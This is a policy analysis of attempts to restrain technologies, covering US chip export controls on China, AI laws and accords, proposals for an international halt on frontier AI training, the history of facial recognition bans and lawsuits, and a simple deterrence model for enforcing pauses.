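Export controls restrict what a developer can build, whatever it promises or discloses. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded with versions that had slower connections to other chips. A year later the department closed that gap by judging chips mainly on their total processing performance:

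TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400, so at first the company could sell it there without a licence.

The rules have since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to much of the world, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May. In April 2025 officials required a licence for the H20, then said in July that they would grant one. The government later arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the same score as the H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese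 customers if the government received 25 per cent. A January 2026 rule put such sales under case-by-case review and limited their volume to half what a supplier sells to American customers.

To help domestic suppliers grow, Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so permission to export did not guarantee sales. In August 2026 Nvidia assumed no data-centre sales in China when forecasting its revenue for the next quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. By then, China's policy was probably restricting legal sales of the H200 at least as much as US policy was.

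That forecast does not count smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This wide range shows how poorly the American government can track chips after their first sale. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which rules on shipping chips generally don't prevent.

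### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

There is good reason to think that export controls have slowed Chinese AI development, but nobody has measured the effect well. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. But American companies also spend far more, so part of that gap would exist without the controls.

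Better methods can partly make up for missing chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a developer has k times less computing power than a rival, and efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, it can match the rival's current model after

t = ln k / ln g years

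A developer with a tenth of the computing power is about two years behind if g is 3, but less than seven months behind if g is 60. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that both developers have the same methods and that the weaker one gets no more chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had made with slower connections to comply with the first version of the rules.

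Controls on chipmaking equipment may stay effective longer than controls on chips, because they limit China's ability to replace the chips it can't import. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But the controls also give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own equipment, and if they succeed, the United States will lose its main means of pressure.

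American officials designed the export controls to preserve their country's lead in AI. A larger lead could make it safer for American companies to slow down, as Amodei argues, but they could equally use it to go faster. The controls therefore do more to limit one country's access to AI than to contain the technology in general.

### China's own rules

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so officials screen for political dissent as well as danger. The rules don't cover AI that a company researches or develops without offering it to the public.

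Before China's restrictions on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba said they would disable humanlike custom agents, the South China Morning Post reported. Chinese officials can block a chatbot before it reaches the market, which no American state can do. But like the Commission, they have paid much less attention to what a model might do inside the company that trained it.

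### The White House Accord and Congress

President Trump has resisted binding limits on AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in September 2026 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a dedicated board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

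The accord could still affect how companies behave. An auditor may record problems that a board would rather keep off the record, and breaking a promise made beside the president would be embarrassing. But the companies choose how to carry out the accord, and it contains no agreed limit that auditors could use to judge when a model is too dangerous to train.

Several members of Congress want more than that. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill sets penalties of up to 250,000 dollars per violation per day, or about 91 million dollars for a violation that lasts a year. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban the release of advanced models that had not gone through a federal evaluation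 programme. Amodei's November proposals would add a power to stop training, and Senator Sanders wants to pause development altogether.

Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That makes hearings and votes more likely from January 2027. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

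### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two countries had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

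An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding if one country's agents broke into the other's systems. But it does not restrict either country's developers, and neither government has offered the other a way to check what is being trained in its data centres. The EU is also pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Virkkunen has argued for one, saying that AI incidents often cross borders. But without the United States and China, such an agreement would not cover most frontier developers.

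### Could governments lose the ability to stop?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that governments should prepare now in case they later decide to halt frontier AI. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power but let people keep using existing models. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Rival states would inspect each other.

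The plan depends on the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Restricting a dangerous model after training would therefore mean watching far smaller groups of chips.

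Several trends make the plan harder. Chips are spreading to more countries, sometimes through smugglers. Developers are learning to train one model across separate sites, which could let them keep each site below the size that inspectors monitor. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within five years to keep excluding the same capabilities. Barnett judges efficiency gains, and the creation of a dangerous model, almost impossible to reverse. Governments could more easily reverse a refusal to accept inspections.

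For monitoring, he wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if someone disables the reporting. Inspectors would also need hardware that can distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing everything a company does. Prototypes exist, but they would have to withstand tampering by a state. In the meantime, governments could encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, to keep the chips in fewer places. Governments could also station permanent inspectors at companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, and require the companies to report their capabilities and hardware.

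The American and Soviet governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, so Barnett's plan is not absurd. Its weakest point is timing. He admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early, but that argument would apply in any year. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one. If today's models meet that definition, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests they might, it is already too late for the easiest version of the plan, in which governments would never have to monitor how people use existing models.

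### Objections to state control

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Executive decisions can be much faster, as the changes to the H20 rules showed, but a government can loosen a rule as quickly as it tightened it, so companies and rival states can't base their plans on a restriction that might disappear within three months.

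Regulatory capture is a risk here too, but the state laws guard against it by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties. The loss of the bans in California and New York suggests that industry influence can also weaken the rules for everyone. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they become richer.

The present laws apply wherever a company's customers are, so moving its headquarters would not help it escape them. It could instead keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. A company could more easily evade a ban on training by moving abroad, which is why Barnett insists on an international system.

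Such a system would give governments a lot of power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures and favour building an "off switch" for AI, followed by an international halt. They see a moderate risk that a halt would lock in a bad political order, and a high risk of this if the US government raced to build advanced AI and control it alone. Both ratings are judgements, but the first counts against the policy they prefer. An agency able to monitor every large data centre could also abuse its access, so legislators would need to limit what it can see and who can use that access.

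Barnett and Scher also accept that a halt would delay the benefits of AI. Letting people use existing models would preserve some of those benefits, but not the medical discoveries a more capable model might have made. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely one thinks disaster is, and MIRI's researchers think it far more likely than most governments do.

### What the laws have held back so far

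The clearest restrictions are on particular products. The EU has banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and Chinese rules led companies to withdraw some companion services. The United States has stopped most legal sales of its best chips to China. Europe's rules for general-purpose models and US state laws are not publicly known to have stopped any training run or release, though a company may have quietly delayed one to complete its paperwork.

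Chip controls have been in place since 2022, longer than any AI company's pause, but the government has changed what they cover almost every year. California's transparency law is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet.

Major Western developers cannot easily sell to the public without falling under the transparency laws. The important holdouts are governments. The United States has no binding federal limit on training frontier models, China has none that outsiders can check, and each can cite the other as a reason to wait. Smuggling and foreign data centres weaken export controls on chips but do not make them useless, because a large training run needs many working chips.

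Much of the testing and reporting would have happened without legislation, since frontier companies had already published safety policies. The laws make it harder for companies to stop entirely, although California lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Without export controls, Chinese developers would almost certainly have bought more Nvidia chips between 2022 and 2025, but it is much less clear how much more capable their models would be.

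Governments have loosened restrictions on AI when those restrictions became expensive. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems after companies complained that they could not prepare in time, and the US reopened chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. The European Commission has not yet had to decide whether to order a frontier model off the European market, which would deprive European businesses of a tool their American competitors could still use.

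## Facial recognition under all four routes

Researchers, activists, companies and states have all tried to restrain facial recognition. Comparing their results avoids a problem with the earlier cases, where differences between technologies may explain why one route did better than another.

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to another. Verification compares one face with one record, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification searches many records for one face, as when a detective compares a still from a security camera with a collection of mugshots. Most of the controversy is about identification.

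### The Gender Shades audits

Police were already using facial recognition widely when the best-known research on it appeared. Buolamwini and Gebru noted in *Gender Shades* (2018) that American police face recognition networks included at least 117 million people. The study tested a simpler task, deciding whether a face was male or female.

Existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each portrait by sex and, with a dermatologist's help, by skin type. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

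Overall error rates were between 6 and 12 per cent, but they were far higher for darker-skinned women than for any other group. The gap was just as wide among the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, so poor photographs did not fully explain it.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies before publishing. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test on software available in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The figures are percentages of faces misclassified.

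| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

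All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and the two companies audited for the first time did worse than them on darker-skinned women. This suggests that naming the companies publicly helped, though nobody knows how Amazon's software performed in 2017, so it may have been improving too. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove gender classification from its face software.

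Neither audit tested identification. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms and found similar disparities in verification. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

A vendor can answer such findings by selling better software. IBM tried to do so by building a more varied training set, using photographs that people had posted on Flickr without asking their permission. Greater accuracy also doesn't help people who object to surveillance itself, and it makes the software more threatening to someone who fears that the police will identify everyone at a demonstration.

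### From an audit to a campaign

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Amazon was marketing its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police. The ACLU then used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80 per cent confidence, whereas Amazon advised police to require 99 per cent. The criticism was fair, but police departments did not have to follow that advice.

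Campaigners also lobbied investors. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* records that shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May 2020, but the proposals failed. Two days before the vote, a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, and protests against police violence were spreading across the country. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* reports that activists warned facial recognition could lead to unjust arrests at the demonstrations.

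Amazon gave way two weeks later. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the audits and years of pressure from campaigners and investors. The timing suggests the protests were decisive, since two years of campaigning had not persuaded the company. But without the campaign, protesters might not have had a demand about facial recognition ready.

### What the companies promised in June 2020

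IBM acted first, in a letter to Congress on 8 June. IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Existing clients would still get support, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. The words "general purpose" left room for custom work. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract, worth about 55 million pounds, for a biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officers search for faces.

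Amazon's promise of 10 June was narrower. Its announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, exempted organisations that use the software to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon hoped that Congress would use the year to write rules, but Congress passed none. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt", according to Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020). Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice in May 2021 and does not appear to have lifted it since, so the critics underestimated how long it would last. However, Amazon never made clear in 2020 whether "police" included federal agencies, and in 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition.

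Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. There is still no such law, and Microsoft's terms have continued to exclude those departments. Its pledge did not mention federal agencies or police abroad.

### Clearview AI and the vendors that stayed

These three companies were not the main suppliers of face searches to American police. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a search with DataWorks Plus software that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. DataWorks Plus, NEC and Rank One all continued to supply police.

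Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. A customer uploads a picture and receives possible matches with links to where they appeared. The US Park Police stopped using Clearview in June 2020, and the Fish and Wildlife Service subscribed the same month, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). A vendor that doesn't adopt the restraint of others could pick up customers they turn away, as could a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders.

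Clearview is also cheap enough for small police forces. Bastrop County in Texas approved a $17,100 contract in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Houston-area police withdraw proposed $288K Clearview AI facial recognition contract* reports that the sheriff of much larger Harris County withdrew his proposal that November, saying only that the proposal was not ready. The article also reports Clearview's claim that it holds more than 100 billion images.

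### City bans and borrowed searches

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban didn't cover private businesses or federal agents. The city's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, so the ban changed little for them. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and more than a dozen other places followed. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also banning businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

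Some lawmakers later relaxed their restrictions or let them expire. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes in 2022, when its murder rate was among the highest in the country. Virginia stopped local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval in 2021. A year later it let them resume with software that scored at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests, a condition that addressed the inaccuracy researchers had exposed. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

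Police can also get round a ban by asking another force to run the search. The *Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had done this. In 2025 it reported that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending live face-match alerts to officers' phones, despite the city's limits on such surveillance.

Borrowing became the main issue in Milwaukee in February 2026. Police there had no facial recognition system and no written procedure, but they sent pictures to agencies that had a system. Residents testified for more than three hours at a public hearing. Officials then admitted that the practice was continuing, and the chair of the Fire and Police Commission said her trust had diminished. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that commissioners openly discussed ordering the chief to stop. The next day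 the department announced a moratorium on all use, including borrowed searches. The county sheriff, who had been exploring the technology, stopped as well, according to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026). Campaigners won quickly, helped by a commission that had the power to act if the police did not.

### The Illinois biometric law

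The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since a 2019 court ruling they have not had to prove harm beyond the violation itself. A company that scanned a million people without consent could therefore owe at least $1 billion.

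Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook shut the system down worldwide and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, but the cost of the lawsuit must have mattered. Its parent company, Meta, has since brought back facial recognition for narrower uses, such as detecting scam adverts that feature celebrities.

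The ACLU used the same law against Clearview. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to serve Illinois state and local agencies, including police, until 2027. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the people whose faces it had copied received a right to 23 per cent of the company's value. A court approved this in 2025, although it means the victims gain if Clearview grows.

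The Act does not cover government agencies, so residents can't use it to sue a police department for running a search. Legislators also weakened it in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment per company, however many times the company scanned them.

### Europe's bans and their exceptions

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned the untargeted copying of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, the practice Clearview depends on. It also bans software that infers emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and software that infers traits such as race, religion or political opinions from people's faces.

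Police may not identify people in public places in real time, with three exceptions. They may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one, within 24 hours if the case is urgent.

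The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning them, and the EU has postponed its rules for that category. The Act does not cover national security. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Whether this use of facial recognition broke the Act depended partly on how quickly the police processed the images.

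Several European regulators had already fined Clearview under older privacy law. The fines included 20 million euros each in France, Italy and Greece and 30.5 million in the Netherlands. Clearview has no office in the EU, and regulators have struggled to collect. In Britain the company is still fighting a 2022 fine and an order to delete data. It argues that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

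### Police and immigration use today

In the United States, facial recognition has expanded most in immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents can use an app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone in the street and see a name and sometimes an immigration status. Officials said agents had used it more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό* reports that, according to internal documents, people cannot refuse a scan, and that Illinois and Chicago have sued over the app.

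ICE also plans to extend the technology to local officers who enforce immigration law on its behalf. This could let more than 1,000 local agencies search over 250 million government records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reported that some local police had access by June 2026. A city that bans facial recognition is unlikely to join such a programme, but it can't stop federal agents from scanning people on its streets.

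Customs and Border Protection, which built Mobile Fortify, has separately bought 15 Clearview licences for its intelligence staff. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* puts the price at $225,000 for one year. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* reports that Democratic senators have introduced a bill to ban both border agencies from using facial recognition and make them delete the data.

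European use is growing as well. At its borders, the EU now records the faces and fingerprints of most short-stay visitors from outside the bloc. Britain, outside the EU, uses live facial recognition more freely than the AI Act would allow. Police park camera vans in busy streets and check everyone who passes against a watchlist. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of vans from 10 to 50.

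### Solved crimes and wrongful arrests

Police say the software gives them leads in cases that would otherwise go cold. Milwaukee's chief said his force had used it only for violent crime. His officers' union argued that a match merely starts an investigation, and that the city should have written safeguards for the tool instead of giving it up, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. Clearview AI's press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) credits an operation using its software with finding 34 children and teenagers, but gives no independent evidence of how many the police would have found without it.

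London's Metropolitan Police reports that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 10 false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The results are impressive, but officers might have caught many of these suspects later by other means.

Evidence on crime rates is more limited. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities and found that police adoption of facial recognition was associated with less violent crime. Cities that adopt the software may also make other changes, so the software may not be the cause. *Politico* found that New Orleans police requested 19 searches in roughly the first year after the city relaxed its ban, and that these led to one arrest.

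The size of the database affects the risk of a false match. If f is the chance that photographs of two different people look similar enough to match, then a search of M photographs produces on average

M × f false matches

If f were one in a billion, a watchlist of 10,000 would produce one false match for every 100,000 faces scanned. A single search of 60 billion photographs would produce about 60. Real systems use different thresholds and show only the best candidates, but those candidates can be strangers who look very much like the suspect.

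A detective may then put the stranger in a line-up, where a witness picks him because he resembles the culprit. The second identification seems to confirm the first but isn't independent of it. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after false matches, and that many departments had arrested suspects without other evidence. Williams spent 30 hours in jail. Porcha Woodruff, also arrested in Detroit, was eight months pregnant. Angela Lipps of Tennessee alleges in a lawsuit that she was held for six months after a North Dakota investigation that used Clearview.

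These cases are few compared with the number of searches, but police often don't tell defendants they used the software, so the true number of cases is probably higher. Witnesses also pick the wrong person without software, and nobody has measured whether facial recognition prevents more wrongful arrests than it causes.

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone solely because of a match. Lawton, Oklahoma, adopted a similar rule before buying any software. Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton* adds that every search must have a case number and leave a permanent record. Such rules address mistakes and some abuses but do little for people who object to having their faces in the database.

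### Five questions for each route

| Route | What stopped | For how long | Who held out | What would have happened anyway | What restraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Microsoft's gender classification; other products improved | Since 2022 | Amazon, which disputed the findings | Accuracy would have improved, probably more slowly | Little, because accurate software sells better |
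| Activists | Police use in Milwaukee; elsewhere, they helped to win bans | Since February 2026 in Milwaukee | Federal agents and other police forces | Milwaukee was preparing to buy its own system | Police gave up a tool they valued |
| Companies | IBM's general product; Amazon's and Microsoft's sales to US police | Since 2020, with gaps | Clearview, NEC and other specialists | Most police would have used the specialists | Little, because police were a small market for all three |
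| States | Use by some cities; Facebook's tagging; Clearview's private sales; most live police identification in the EU | One year in Virginia, over seven in San Francisco | Federal agencies and places without bans | Facebook might have limited tagging anyway, but probably later | New Orleans and Virginia relaxed their bans when police wanted the tool back |

None of the four routes has visibly reduced the total use of facial recognition. No national count of searches exists, but federal scanning alone has grown so much that total use is very unlikely to have fallen since 2020. Researchers made the software more accurate, companies changed who sold it, and campaigners and councils kept it out of some police departments.

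The Illinois law achieved the most against private companies. It gave ordinary people a reason to sue and made each unlawful scan expensive, so Facebook and Clearview changed their practices far beyond Illinois. City bans had no comparable penalty, which may be one reason officers could get other agencies to run searches for them for years before anyone noticed. The strongest restrictions fell mainly on businesses, while police and immigration agencies, the users campaigners feared most, were exempt or never covered.

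## How the routes compare across the cases

The answers to the five questions vary a lot, even between measures that used the same route. Three of the nine cases have two rows because each covered two measures.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Main holdouts | What would probably have happened anyway | Did it survive when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Publication of some results | 1940–42, then army control | The Paris group in 1939 | Secrecy about 18 months later | Collapsed in 1939, held in wartime |
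| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments | About seven months, then funding rules | None known | Research would have started sooner | Hardly tested |
| AI researchers' protests | GPT-2's full release; Google's work on Maven | Nine months; Google's weapons pledge lasted under seven years | Rival developers, Palantir | Others did the work | Google dropped its pledge |
| Responsible Care | No product or process | Since 1988 | Most chemical firms | Pollution would have fallen; accidents perhaps not | Members could avoid the cost |
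| DNA screening | Some sales to unsuitable buyers | Since 2009 | Suppliers that don't screen | Patchier screening | Yes, despite cheaper rivals |
| AI companies' pauses | Some training and one release | Mostly days or weeks | Google, Chinese developers | Accidents would have forced most of them | Pledges weakened, but some delays went ahead |
| GM crops | New approvals, most planting, most supermarket ingredients | Approvals 1998–2004; planting until now | The Americas | Labelling and a few national bans | Yes, except for animal feed |
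| AI protest and data centres | No training; dozens of building projects | Six months to permanently | Places that want data centres | Many projects would have failed | Residents held firm; Texas did not |
| Nuclear treaty | Spread to more states | Since 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | More nuclear states | South Korea stayed, North Korea left |
| Biological convention | Openly admitted programmes | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union, in secret | Britain and the US had already stopped | The Soviet Union cheated |
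| AI laws and chip controls | Some products; most sales of top chips to China | Chips since 2022, with changes | Governments that set no limit on training | Much of the testing; more chips in China | Governments loosened several rules |
| Facial recognition | Some police use, some sales, Facebook's tagging | One year to more than seven | Federal agencies, specialist vendors | Police would have used other vendors | Some places relaxed their bans |

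### Who paid and who could refuse

Most of the restraints that lasted for decades, such as Responsible Care and Europe's refusal of GM crops, required participants to give up little. South Korea and the DNA companies gave something up, but South Korea had support from its American ally, and the DNA companies had support from large pharmaceutical customers. Nobody compensates an AI company for the revenue it loses by waiting, which is probably one reason AI companies' pauses have been short.

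The more successful measures usually worked through a few people who controlled something everyone else needed. A handful of journal editors could keep fission papers out of print, and five environment ministers could block a seed for the whole EU. Such control fails when someone finds a way round it, for example when a company builds its own power plant for a data centre or a police force has another force run a search for it.

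Restraint often moved the work elsewhere instead of ending it, which matters most when the danger can cross borders.

The AI measures look short-lived compared with the treaties, but they are also new. Responsible Care was 14 years old when its American association decided to require outside audits, and the nuclear treaty had been in force for 27 years when the IAEA adopted its Additional Protocol. AI laws may also improve over time, though AI is changing much faster than nuclear reactors did.

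### Loke's six self-governance efforts

Loke and Harrison each studied several cases, Loke to learn what helps private actors restrain themselves and Harrison to learn what protest achieves. Both acknowledged that they had worked quickly.

Loke gathered 20 leads from web searches, the literature and colleagues, then spent one or two hours on each. He gave each effort 1, 3 or 5 points for how private it was (P), how far it concerned technology (T) and how far it addressed harm to third parties (E). The overall score was a weighted average:

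(2P + 2T + E) / 5

Harm to third parties counted half as much as each of the other two criteria, so a fully private effort with little bearing on outsiders (5, 5, 1) would tie at 4.2 with one that addressed a serious public danger but involved the government moderately (3, 5, 5). Loke used the scores and his own judgement to pick seven efforts, then dropped one because he could find too little about it.

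In the remaining six he identified five favourable factors: a visible risk, the threat of government regulation, a small field, support from gatekeepers, and support from respected scientists. The most successful efforts had all or nearly all of them, although the fission physicists faced no threat of regulation. An effort in nanotechnology lacked a visible risk, one in synthetic biology lacked support from gatekeepers, and both failed.

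Loke says these factors make self-governance more likely to occur, but his sample includes only cases where it did. Testing the claim would require comparing them with fields in which nobody tried. His cases can at most suggest why some attempts went better than others, and even then, five factors can be made to fit almost any pattern in six cases, many of them from biotechnology.

Loke had also planned to score how far the participants' interests conflicted, but he left this out because he didn't have enough information. By late 2026 frontier AI had four of his five factors. Accidents had made the risk visible, Congress had bills before it, only a few companies were at the frontier, and leading scientists were calling for limits. The companies still managed only short pauses. The lack of the fifth factor, a gatekeeper, could explain this, but so could the money each company stood to lose.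 Without a score for conflicting interests, Loke's study can't separate the two explanations.

### Harrison's estimates for protest

Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them and why people wanted to stop them. He spent two to four hours on each case. He counted both public advocacy and demonstrations as protest, and defined protest's influence as the chance of the outcome with protest minus the chance without it.

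| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's shift towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| National bans on CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), late 1970s | 5–25 |
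| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear weapon | 1–15 |

Harrison thinks protest affected the national decisions on nuclear arms and CFCs more than the international agreements that followed. That is plausible, because a treaty needs several governments and a protest movement usually influences only one or two. But all these estimates are Harrison's, so the pattern may reflect his general view of politics more than the history.

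Harrison's ranges express only his own uncertainty, although he labels them confidence intervals. He has taken part in AI protests, which doesn't make his figures wrong but is a good reason for someone else to repeat the exercise. Several historians could estimate the same effects without seeing each other's numbers, which would at least show how much the estimates depend on who makes them.

### What a breach has to cost

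Some simple arithmetic shows how the routes can add to one another. Suppose a company gains g by breaking a pause, inspectors catch a breach with probability d, and the fine is F. A company that cares only about money will keep the pause if

dF > g, or F > g / d

If continuing alone is worth 10 units to a company and inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 40 to deter it. A fine of 20 would be too small, even though it is twice the gain, because the company would expect to pay only 5.

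Activists can damage the company's reputation, and other businesses can stop buying from it. If these responses cost the company R and X when it is caught, the condition becomes

d(F + R + X) > g

With R at 8 and X at 12, any fine above 20 is enough. Campaigners and customers can impose such losses without waiting for a legislature, but only if somebody discovers the breach. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators help by raising d. If they double it from one in four to one in two, the total loss needed falls from 40 to 20. An official with the power to shut down the training run can take away the gain. The company then keeps its 10 units only when it escapes detection, so even with d at one in four, a fine above 30 is enough without help from campaigners or customers.

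Current fines look small by this standard. If one breach in four is detected, New York's maximum of 3 million dollars for a repeat violation would deter only breaches worth less than 750,000 dollars. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, that is 1.5 billion euros, which would deter breaches worth up to 375 million. Such a company takes in nearly a billion euros a week, so a short head start could easily be worth more than New York's fine and might be worth more than the EU's.

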